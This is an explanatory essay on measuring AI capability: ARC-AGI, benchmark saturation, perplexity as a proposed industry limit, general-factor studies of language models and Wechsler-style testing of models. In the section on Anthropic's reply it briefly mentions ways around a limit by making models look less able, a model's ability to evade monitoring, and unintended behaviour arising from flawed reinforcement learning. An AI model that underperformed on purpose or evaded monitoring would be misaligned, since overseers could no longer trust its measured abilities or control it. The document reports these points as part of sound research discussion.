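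Scores on different tests can also rise at different times. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey from March 2026, describes models that scored over 90% in many categories of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, but below 20% on ARC-AGI-2. The survey treats breadth of knowledge and fluid reasoning as independent challenges. A newer model has almost solved ARC-AGI-2, but anyone who had judged the earlier models by MMLU alone would have badly overestimated their reasoning.

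ARC-AGI-3 replaced the fixed puzzles with interactive environments that resemble simple video games. Nobody tells the player the goal, so it has to explore, work out what counts as success and make a plan. *ARC Prize 2025* also lists memory among the new requirements. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people, so a lot of wandering lowers it. At the launch in March 2026, people could solve every environment, and the leading AI models scored under 1%. Models were by then close to the maximum score on ARC-AGI-1, so their success at learning rules from grids had evidently carried over very little to learning the rules of a game.

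By November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup, and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models. A setup is the software that connects a model to the test, and it can determine how the model receives the state of the game, what it can keep in memory and how long it can work. The setup can affect rankings as well as scores. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup, which is higher than Astra's score with that setup but lower than Astra's score with the adapted one.

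GPT-4.5's persona prompt raised a similar question about which score to believe. For Astra, the answer depends on what the adaptation contributed. If it removed an obstacle, such as a format that the model handles badly, the higher score is more accurate, as it would be for a test-taker who was given their glasses. If engineers supplied a strategy for exploring or remembering, they did some of the work themselves and, in Chollet's terms, added to the model's priors.

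### Why researchers keep replacing their tests

Even a fair test eventually becomes too easy. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, on which GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% by 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating. AI companies then largely stopped reporting their MMLU results. Researchers call a test saturated when scores approach a ceiling like this.

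A harder test separates the models again, but its scores can't be compared directly with those from the earlier test. The rise from 3% to 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 is easy to interpret because both scores come from the same test, but subtracting a score on ARC-AGI-1 from one on ARC-AGI-3 would be meaningless. Publishers of intelligence tests link old and new editions by giving both to the same people and comparing the results. AI researchers can likewise run old models on new tests, but if those models all score near zero (a floor effect), the comparison may be useless.

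Measuring how well a model predicts text avoids some of these difficulties. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) observes that this measure has held up remarkably well while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

### How perplexity works

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as maths problems and programming, and the training process rewards successful attempts. Perplexity measures how well the pretrained model predicts text that was not in its training data.

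Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that after "I" the model gives "really" a probability of 1/8, then gives "like" a probability of 1/2 and "chocolate" a probability of 1/4. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 2.08, 0.69 and 1.39. Their average, 1.39, is the log-perplexity, which researchers also call the loss. Raising *e* to the power of 1.39 gives a perplexity of 4, so the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

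The calculation takes little computing and needs no judges. Text prediction is a single task, but like Turing's conversation it can draw on many abilities. A system can predict the next line of a proof more easily if it can follow the proof, and it can predict what a character in a novel will say more easily if it has some idea of what she wants.

### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's reply

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies use perplexity to compare their progress and inform shared safety standards. He argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes mainly from training a predictor on a very large amount of data, and that most other techniques only put that intelligence to use. If he is right, a measure of prediction tracks the source of a model's abilities rather than one of the results, as a benchmark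 does.

Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross them until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit should be. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a week later OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for limits on how intelligent AI becomes, with safeguards before each increase.

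According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), OpenAI also measured log-perplexity on a set of its internal source code and published figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) adds that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and that OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

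The fall from 0.99 to 0.76 corresponds to a fall in perplexity from about 2.7 to 2.1. Nobody could guess from those two numbers that one model was good at conversation and the other at research mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. Perplexity's meaning is much less clear as a measure of ability than as a measure of prediction, which is a serious difficulty for anyone who has to decide where to set a limit.

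Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees serious drawbacks in using it as a limit. His main objection is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. He compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures.

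| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. Mowshowitz draws a similar conclusion from OpenAI's curve, which barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved enormously.

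Kaplan also expects companies to find ways around a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises his argument that changes to training could make the loss look worse without making the model weaker, at almost no cost. People usually train to a test to raise their scores, but a limit would give companies a reason to make their models look less able than they are. Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of unintended behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

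These objections are strong against a limit based on perplexity alone, but weaker against Pachocki's proposal, which also called for other measurements, though it made perplexity central. Kaplan would also track the finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Averaging these measurements would make little sense, because a modest capability score doesn't make up for a strong ability to evade monitoring.

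Losses are also hard to compare between companies, because each company measures loss on its own text and divides that text into tokens in its own way. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so a company that uses them gets a higher average loss per token even if its model predicts the text equally well. Averaging per character would correct for token length, but the texts would still differ. Companies could all use the same public text, but they could then train on it. For now, only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, as Faisal reports from Kaplan's article.

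In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress perplexity misses in open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose about 52% as fast as among the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. The result was similar whether perplexity was measured on code, web pages or a mixture, which suggests that OpenAI's use of code matters less than one might expect. If the estimate also holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

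## Whether abilities rise and fall together, in people and in AI models

Perplexity leaves out much of what reinforcement learning adds to a model, but it would still be a useful guide if models that predict text better were also better at most other things. Any test used in place of many depends on a similar condition. Vocabulary can stand in for a whole battery only if people who know more words also tend to reason better, remember more and solve more puzzles. Scores on the different tasks have to rise and fall together from one person to the next, though they don't have to be equally high. Abilities may rise and fall together in one group and not in another, so a test that works well as a shortcut for people may work badly for AI models.

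### Spearman's finding and how far one subtest can go

In 1904 Spearman compared schoolchildren's standing in subjects such as classics, French and mathematics with their ability to tell musical notes apart, and found that all of these measures correlated positively. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) describes it as robust across test batteries, populations and cultures. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) puts the average correlation between human mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, and reports that researchers have found a general factor in orangutans, dogs and deer.

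Spearman attributed the pattern to a general factor, g. A test's loading is its correlation with g. If g is the only thing that two tests have in common, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 correlate at 0.48. Factor analysis estimates the loadings from the correlations. The square of a loading is the share of the variance in that test's scores that g accounts for, which is 64% for the first test and 36% for the second. Across a whole battery of tests, g typically accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance in people's scores. The rest comes from narrower abilities and chance.

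These figures allow a rough estimate of how well one subtest predicts the total. In the illustrative battery of ten subtests with an average correlation of 0.45, a typical subtest correlates with the composite at (1 + 9 × 0.45) / √50.5, or 0.71. Vocabulary's correlation is usually somewhat higher, because it is one of the subtests most closely related to the rest. If its average correlation with the other nine were 0.50, its correlation with the composite would be 0.77. This is partly because the composite includes the Vocabulary score, and leaving that score out lowers the correlation to 0.71.

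With a correlation of 0.77 between Vocabulary and IQ, people whose Vocabulary score is equivalent to an IQ of 130 have an average IQ of 123, and 95% of them have IQs between about 105 and 142. Vocabulary alone could be enough for a researcher comparing the average ability of two large groups, but not for a clinician assessing one person, because that range runs from slightly above average to exceptional.

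### Three explanations of the positive manifold

The simplest explanation for why abilities rise and fall together is a common cause. Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy, and later psychologists proposed processing speed, the efficiency of nerve cells, or a particular network in the brain. If such a cause exists, people with more of it should do better at all kinds of mental tasks.

Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, showed in 1916 that the correlations don't require a common cause. He supposed that the mind has many small, independent processes and that each test draws on a sample of them. If there are 1,000 processes and each test uses 500 at random, any two tests will share about 250, half of what each uses, and their scores will correlate at about 0.5. That is close to the figure for people, although the example includes no general ability. Process overlap theory, which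 Kovacs and Conway published in 2016, develops a similar idea.

In 2006 van der Maas and colleagues proposed a third explanation, mutualism, in which abilities help each other to grow. A child with a good memory learns words faster, a larger vocabulary makes reading easier, and reading supplies facts to reason about. Abilities that were unrelated at birth could become correlated in this way.

Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical pattern, from psychological g, a single capacity that causes it. Supporters of sampling and mutualism accept the pattern but deny that a single capacity causes it. A tester who only wants to predict one score from another doesn't need to settle this dispute, because all three theories predict positive correlations among people. But the theories have different implications for a system that did not develop as people do. If the correlations come from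 how children learn, for example, there is no particular reason to expect them in a machine that learned by predicting text.

### Weaker correlations among people with high scores

Even among people, how much one test reveals about other abilities depends on the level of ability. Detterman and Daniel reported in 1989 that mental tests correlate most strongly in groups with low IQs. A possible reason is that a serious weakness in something most tasks require, such as attention, lowers all of a person's scores. Once attention is good enough, performance depends more on each task's specific demands. This fits Wechsler's view of intellectual ability as a necessary minimum.

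A single test is therefore better at detecting general difficulties than at describing what a very able person is good at. This may matter for AI, because people usually most want to compare the strongest systems. But the human pattern may not hold for models, because their weaknesses may have quite different causes.

### A general factor in 591 language models

Ilić and Gignac looked for a positive manifold in the results of language models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In March 2024 the site listed scores for 3,862 models, but many were near copies of each other. The researchers removed models with similar results or names, which left 591. They assembled 12 tests from existing benchmarks, covering school mathematics, common sense, reading, and knowledge of subjects such as law and medicine.

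All 66 correlations between the tests were positive, with an average of 0.73. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, well above the figure usually found in people. Ilić and Gignac had expected four narrower factors, for reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge, but they found support for only one, which combined reading with knowledge.

If the 12 tests correlate with one another at 0.73 on average, a typical test correlates with the total at about 0.87, compared with 0.71 in the illustrative human battery. A single test therefore appears to predict overall performance better for language models than for people. However, the correlations vary widely between pairs of tests. A test of choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene correlated at 0.95 with a test of working out what an ambiguous sentence means, but at only 0.37 with a set of elementary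 mathematics questions. Using the everyday scenes as the only test would therefore have revealed much more about the models' reading than about their arithmetic.

The difference from people is also partly due to the tests. Half of them had hundreds or thousands of questions, which reduces the chance errors that weaken correlations. But the average correlation among the six shortest tests was 0.63, still higher than in people. More importantly, all 12 tests used text, and none measured spatial ability. The verbal subtests of the Wechsler scales also correlate more strongly with each other, at about 0.55 to 0.60, than mental tests in general do. Leaving out the abilities most likely to differ tends to produce a strong general factor.

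Ilić and Gignac leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning learned knowledge and expertise. Intelligence tests are supposed to present new problems, but a model's training data may contain many similar questions, and two of the tests were high school history exams. They recall that in 2011, after IBM's Watson computer won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed a challenge in which computers would take a new battery of intelligence tests written by experts. In the easier version, programmers could supply extra data and algorithms for the tests, while in the harder one the computer would have to organise the information itself.

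The positive manifold doesn't show whether the general factor reflects intelligence or achievement, since exam marks in different school subjects also correlate. This leaves the question open but doesn't justify dismissing the factor. A general factor of achievement would still let one exam predict others, but it would predict less well how a model handles a problem unlike anything in its training data.

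### Why studies find one factor, three or eight

Other researchers have found different numbers of factors. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three, which correspond to reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight, including understanding long documents, following instructions and ethical judgement. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found one factor in a July 2026 leaderboard.

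| Study | Models | Tests | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | three |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | one general, one for reading and knowledge |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | eight |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | one |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | one |

Much of the disagreement comes from the methods, including the rule for deciding which factors are large enough to keep. Maimon and colleagues kept every factor that accounted for more variance than a single test does, and aimed to capture 85% of the total variance. Zhu and Krakauer used a stricter rule called parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it is larger than those in random data of the same size. A study with 44 varied tests can also yield more separate factors than one with five.

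Maimon and colleagues also assumed that their eight skills were uncorrelated. This makes the skills easier to name, but it spreads whatever is common to all the tests across several factors instead of showing it as a general factor. Their result is therefore compatible with a strong general factor, just as Thurstone's primary abilities turned out to be. It does show that a total can hide differences, because two models with almost the same rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, had quite different skill profiles. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflicting counts partly to test batteries that don't cover enough abilities. Psychologists spent decades broadening theirs, and testing AI models may require a different range of abilities.

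Researchers can also assume a single factor. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, wanted to compare models that had never taken the same tests. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using this formula:

score = σ(*α* × (*C* − *D*))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* determines how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ turns the result into a score between 0% and 100%, which is 50% when capability equals difficulty. Ho and colleagues estimated the capability of GPT-4o at 1.77 and of GPT-5 at 2.65. For an invented benchmark with *D* = 2.2 and *α* = 3, the formula predicts scores of about 22% for GPT-4o and 79% for GPT-5. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Kaplan used to compare OpenAI's models, uses the same approach.

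The formula gives each model only one number, so it could not have revealed a second dimension. Ho and colleagues say that a single number can't fully describe a model, and they chose it for simplicity. The evidence for using one number is that the formula fits the actual scores fairly well, accounting for 81% of the variance on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves working with images, while several of Google's Gemini models showed the reverse.

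Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* takes a similar set of scores and looks for further dimensions with principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted total of the scores that captures the most variance, then the uncorrelated total that captures the most of the rest, and so on. The first component captured about half the variance and gave positive weight to every benchmark that contributed much to it. The second was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at doing tasks on a computer but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Claude.

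Zhu tested the practical question more directly by checking whether scores on some benchmarks predict scores on another. Four of the twelve benchmarks imitate paid work or tasks that require software tools. Zhu predicted each of these from the other eleven, and a model's average on those eleven accounted for 77% of the variance in scores. Using three factors instead of the average raised this to 81%, although the advantage disappeared with some prediction methods. One number therefore predicted most of the variation, but it was an average of eleven benchmarks, so the result supports a composite score more than any single test. Zhu left the leaderboard's only benchmark with images out of the main analysis because too few models had taken it.

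### How size, release date and family can create a general factor

A general factor can arise because a study mixes weak models with strong ones. Suppose one early model scores 20 in mathematics and 30 in general knowledge, and another scores 30 and 20. Two later models score 80 and 90, and 90 and 80. In each generation, the model with the higher mathematics score has the lower general knowledge score. Yet the correlation between the two subjects across all four models is 0.95, because the later models score much higher in both.

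Model size has a similar effect. Larger models have more parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the number of parameters and the general factor, with the largest gains among small models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.64 between scores on 19 kinds of task from one benchmark. Two tasks that involve looking up details in a list correlated at 0.93, but judging statements about sport and working out who is lying correlated at only 0.11. When Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicted, the average correlation fell to 0.48, so size explains some of the positive manifold but leaves much of it unexplained.

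Kearns goes further and argues that the dominant factor in such studies largely reflects the size of the AI models. In Kearns's thesis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. A statistical model that adjusted for size replaced it with three main factors, at 41%, 36% and 14%. But that model also rescaled the scores, because they level off near the top and bottom, and rescaling without adjusting for size gave almost the same three factors. The rescaling, rather than the adjustment for size, therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor.

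Companies now rarely publish the size of their leading models, so recent studies use release dates instead. Krakauer compared 19 models on five benchmarks and found that the first principal component captured 90% of the variance in their scores. Removing the trend over time reduced this to 77%. Zhu's adjustment also weakened the main factor, but the estimate was uncertain enough that the true change could have been zero.

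Krakauer also compared models from the same period, which largely avoids the problem of dates. The first component captured 92% of the variance among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven from the following six months. Krakauer attributes the fall to companies starting to specialise, for example in programming or step-by-step reasoning. This is plausible, but with only seven models in each group, one unusual model could change the figure considerably.

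Krakauer's claim that models gain one ability at the expense of another has weaker support. It relies on the correlations between tests, which averaged −0.24 after removing the first component. Removing what five tests have in common leaves scores that roughly cancel out for each model, so a model that is above zero on one test must be below zero on others. This produces an average correlation of about −0.25 even if there are no trade-offs.

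A different problem is that many models are related. Developers often make new models by training an existing one further, and the new models inherit many of its strengths and weaknesses. A hundred variants of one model provide much less evidence than a hundred independent models would, which is why Ilić and Gignac removed so many. Models from different companies also resemble each other, because they learn from much of the same web text and their developers try to improve on the same well-known benchmarks.

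Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor in models. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Epoch AI regards the distinctive pattern of the Claude models as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on programming did not make them exceptional at advanced mathematics.

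These explanations don't make the correlations false. If larger models really are better at nearly everything, size is a cause of general ability, not just a variable to control for. Zhu makes the same point about release dates, since later models include real improvements. The reason for the correlations affects how long a single test will remain useful. Text prediction, for example, became a worse guide to ability once companies relied more on reinforcement learning.

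How well one benchmark predicts another also depends on which models are compared. A single benchmark can easily separate a 2023 model from a 2026 one, but a buyer usually chooses between current models with fairly similar scores. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.79, the average on Zhu's leaderboard. Among models with only a third of the usual spread on the first benchmark, the correlation would fall to about 0.39, and the buyer would have good reason to look at separate scores.

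### Low scores are different from unrelated scores

Two abilities can be correlated across a group of models even if the group is much worse at one of them. *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, which applied Wechsler's adult scale to language models, reports that the positive manifold holds for verbal comprehension and working memory but fails when perceptual reasoning is included. The six models that could process images did very badly at perceptual reasoning. The table shows their index scores, then each score's distance from the six-model average in standard deviations. The last column is the product of the two distances.

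| Model | Verbal score | Perceptual score | Verbal distance | Perceptual distance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 | 50 | 0.02 | −0.61 | −0.01 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 58 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Gemini Flash | 114 | 50 | −2.15 | −0.61 | 1.31 |
| Gemini Goldfish | 141 | 52 | 0.51 | −0.43 | −0.22 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 138 | 50 | 0.21 | −0.61 | −0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 81 | 0.90 | 2.16 | 1.95 |

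The average of the products is the correlation, 0.49. Wechsler cited almost exactly the same correlation between verbal and practical ability in people. The models' average scores are 136 and 57, but this 79-point gap doesn't affect the correlation, because the calculation uses each score's distance from the average for that ability. If every model gained 79 points in perceptual reasoning, the correlation would still be 0.49.

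Six models are far too few to establish that the positive manifold holds. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.53 to 0.93, and leaving out Gemini Flash would raise the estimate to 0.87. The correlation of −0.08 between perceptual reasoning and working memory looks more like a failure of the manifold, but it is hard to interpret because three of the six models have the lowest possible perceptual score, 50, and three have the highest possible memory score, 150. The test can't show differences among models that share a lowest or highest possible score. The data are too limited to show whether visual ability is related to the others.

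When psychologists test a representative sample of people, the norms set the average of every subtest to 10, so gaps between average scores don't arise as they do with models. Someone who scores well above average on Vocabulary will probably be at least a little above average on puzzles. Human norms don't equalize models' averages in this way. A psychologist who knew only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's verbal score of 145 might expect good perceptual reasoning, and would be badly wrong. With norms from models, the same verbal score could instead suggest poor perceptual reasoning. A straight line fitted to these six models predicts a perceptual score of about 62 for a model with a verbal score of 145.

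In a larger study, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) confirmed a general factor in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks, but also found uneven levels of ability. They gave three psychological tests, in versions with text and with pictures, to ten models that could process images. In one test, the model had to find tokens hidden in boxes without wasting guesses. GPT-5 scored 0.631 out of 1 when it saw only an image of the boxes, and 0.989 when it also received the same information in words. The models generally did worse with images in all three tests. A high score on the general factor therefore did not ensure that a model could apply its abilities to pictures.

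The Turing test is a clearer case of scores that don't rise and fall together, since GPT-4o did no better on it than ELIZA. Anyone who estimated the two systems' other abilities from their win rates would have wrongly judged the systems about equal.

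## What happened when AI models took Wechsler's test

Correlations show whether models that do better on one kind of task also do better on another. A test with human norms can show how their abilities compare with people's. *The performance of ChatGPT and Bing on a computerized adaptive test* (Klein and Kovacs, 2024), an early attempt at this comparison, gave the two chatbots a vocabulary test three times. Both did better than about 95% of people but gave inconsistent answers to 42% of the questions that came up more than once.

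In October 2024, Isaac Galatzer-Levy and colleagues, nearly all of them at Google, made the first large attempt to test AI models with a Wechsler scale. For *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, they gave parts of the WAIS-IV to ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Four models handled only text, so they took only the verbal and working memory subtests. The other six also accepted images, so they took the perceptual subtests too.

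### Turning the test into prompts

A Wechsler examiner reads many questions aloud, but the researchers put each question into a written prompt, with the instructions and example from the manual. They cut the remark that a person may ask for an arithmetic problem to be repeated only once, because models often asked for the repetition instead of answering. They kept instructions such as "Listen", and some models replied that they couldn't hear.

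The written format also gave the models an advantage. A person hears a string of digits once and has to remember it, while a model still has the digits in its input when it answers. It is therefore doubtful whether Digit Span measures memory in a model.

Two clinical psychologists scored the answers and settled ambiguous cases together. They used the norms for people aged 25 to 29, a somewhat arbitrary choice because a model has no age. Young adults are a demanding standard for visual tasks. In Pearson's sample *WAIS-IV Score Report* (2019), a 70-year-old man has a scaled score of 12 on Visual Puzzles for his age, but would get only 8 compared with younger adults.

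The models could not arrange the cubes in Block Design, so the researchers replaced it with Figure Weights, as the scale allows. They left out the processing speed subtests because they saw no way to follow the standard procedure closely enough for human norms to apply. In Coding, for example, a person copies symbols by hand under a time limit, whereas a model's speed depends partly on the hardware it runs on. Without these subtests, the researchers could not calculate a Full Scale IQ for any model.

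### Very high verbal scores and very low perceptual ones

The table shows the index scores of two of the strongest models, with those of the man in the sample report for comparison.

| | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 | 124 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 | 116 |
| Man in the sample report | 145 | 133 | 123 | 134 |

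Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the man have the same verbal score, which is higher than 99.9% of people's. The man's perceptual score is also well above average, but Claude's is at the 10th percentile. GPT-4o has the highest possible working memory score, but about 997 in 1,000 people would beat its perceptual score.

The averages in the last column don't describe any of the models' abilities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average is 21 points below its verbal and memory scores and 43 points above its perceptual score. GPT-4o's average is at least 25 points from each of its three scores. A composite calculated in Wechsler's way would be no more informative. It would be a little higher than the average, at about 128 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 119 for GPT-4o if the three indexes correlate at 0.6.

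The researchers did not report a General Ability Index, which leaves out memory and speed, but it can be estimated from six scaled scores that they did report. GPT-4o scored 15, 16 and 19 on the verbal subtests and 1, 2 and 6 on the perceptual ones. These add up to 59, and the human average is 60, so GPT-4o's index would be about 99. A psychologist who saw only that number would think the model had average ability, although none of its six scores was close to the average of 10.

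Watkins, Glutting and Lei found that the Full Scale IQ still predicted achievement well among children with uneven scores. This is weak evidence for trusting an AI model's total score, because hardly any of those children can have had gaps of 64 or 83 points between verbal and perceptual ability.

A single index can also hide very uneven scores. Gemini Nano, a small model designed to run on a user's own device, had a verbal index of 89, somewhat below average. It earned the top score of 19 on Information, but only 4 on Vocabulary and 1 on Similarities. It could repeat nine digits in order, but no more than three in reverse. All ten models did better on Information than on Similarities, which suggests that they were better at recalling facts than at reasoning about how concepts are related. The stronger models still scored between 13 and 15 on Similarities, well above the human average.

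The researchers concluded that smaller and older versions of the models consistently did worse. Gemini Nano fits this pattern, but some of the verbal scores don't. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 143 on the verbal index, more than the newer GPT-4 Turbo (136) and GPT-4o (141), because it did better on Vocabulary.

Progress was clearer in perceptual reasoning. Claude 3 Opus had an index of 50, the lowest possible, and its successor Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 81. Scores rose from 1 to 8 on Matrix Reasoning and from 1 to 10, the human average, on Figure Weights. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 2 on Visual Puzzles. On Picture Completion, where the test-taker says what is missing from a picture, all six models scored 1.

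The index of 81 therefore depends heavily on the choice of Figure Weights to replace Block Design, since Figure Weights supplied 10 of the 20 points behind the index. If the scale's other spare perceptual subtest, Picture Completion, had been used instead, the total would have been 11 and the index only about 60, judging by GPT-4o, whose total of 9 gave it an index of 58. Such a large effect from one substitution is another reason not to treat "perceptual reasoning" as a single ability in these models.

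### How rare such gaps are among people

Moderate gaps between index scores are common. *Rates of Apparently Abnormal WAIS-4 Patterns in the Normal Population* estimates that 35% of people have two index scores at least 20 points apart, and 16% have two at least 25 points apart. A gap between two specific indexes in a specific direction is less common. The man in the sample report scored 22 points higher on verbal comprehension than on perceptual reasoning, and only 5.7% of the norm sample had a gap that large. Under the WAIS-IV manual's rule of thumb, a gap is unusual if fewer than 15% of people have one as large.

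*The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* reports that 0.2% of people have gaps between verbal and perceptual scores as large as the models', and that 0.1% have gaps as large as theirs between perceptual reasoning and working memory. But it gives the same 0.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gap of 64 points and Gemini Goldfish's gap of 89, although fewer people must have the larger gap. The publisher's table probably groups all gaps above a certain size. Pearson's similar table for a Wechsler scale for young children has a single row for differences of 40 points or more.

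A rough calculation supports this explanation. On a normal curve, 5.7% of people are more than 1.58 standard deviations above the mean. If 5.7% of people have a gap of at least 22 points, the standard deviation of the gap is 22 / 1.58, or about 13.9 points. The top 0.2% begins at 2.88 standard deviations, or about 40 points.

By the same calculation, a gap of 64 points is 4.6 standard deviations above the mean, and about one person in half a million would have a gap that large. The normal curve is unreliable so far from the average, partly because brain injuries can produce large gaps. Even so, probably far fewer than 0.2% of people have profiles like the models'. In a norm sample of 2,200 people, 0.2% is only four or five, and perhaps none of them had a gap as large as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

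### The AIQ Benchmark

Because so many scores were at the top or bottom of the scale, the WAIS-IV could not show much about how models were improving. In May 2026 Galatzer-Levy and colleagues therefore introduced the Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ) Benchmark, which has 428 new questions in nine subtests. Most of the subtests resemble Wechsler's but include much harder questions. The researchers tested six Gemini models and six OpenAI models on the benchmark.

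The 2026 paper also reprints the 2024 Wechsler scores of the six models that accept images, but with two perceptual scores swapped. It gives Claude 3 Opus 52 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, called Gemini Goldfish in 2024, 50. The original scores, 50 for Claude and 52 for Gemini, are almost certainly correct, because in both papers Gemini's three subtest scores add up to 6 and Claude's add up to 2, and a higher total can't produce a lower index.

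The most informative part of the new benchmark is a set of algebra problems that comes in two forms, one in words and one in pictures. In a difficult example, the model learns that:

- three hearts balance a rectangle and a triangle;
- two rectangles balance two squares and a heart;
- three squares balance a heart and a triangle.

The model then has to choose what would balance five rectangles. The three conditions are met if a heart weighs 8 units, a rectangle 11, a triangle 13 and a square 7. Five rectangles then weigh 55 units, so the correct option is two hearts and three triangles, which also weigh 55. The mathematics is the same in both forms, so a model that does much better with words must be having trouble with the pictures.

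For another subtest, the researchers used AI to generate images, then removed an essential part of each with editing software. The model has to identify what is missing, as in Wechsler's Picture Completion. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on six of the nine subtests and lists the Gemini models in order of release.

| Gemini model | Vocabulary | Reversing strings of digits | Algebra in words | Algebra in pictures | Completing patterns | Finding missing parts |
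|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 Flash | 96 | 39 | 46 | 31 | 29 | 53 |
| 1.5 Pro | 97 | 56 | 62 | 28 | 36 | 55 |
| 2.5 Flash | 98 | 67 | 87 | 69 | 53 | 53 |
| 2.5 Pro | 98 | 89 | 90 | 69 | 62 | 63 |
| 3.0 Flash | 98 | 100 | 95 | 92 | 84 | 69 |
| 3.1 Pro | 99 | 100 | 97 | 97 | 80 | 80 |

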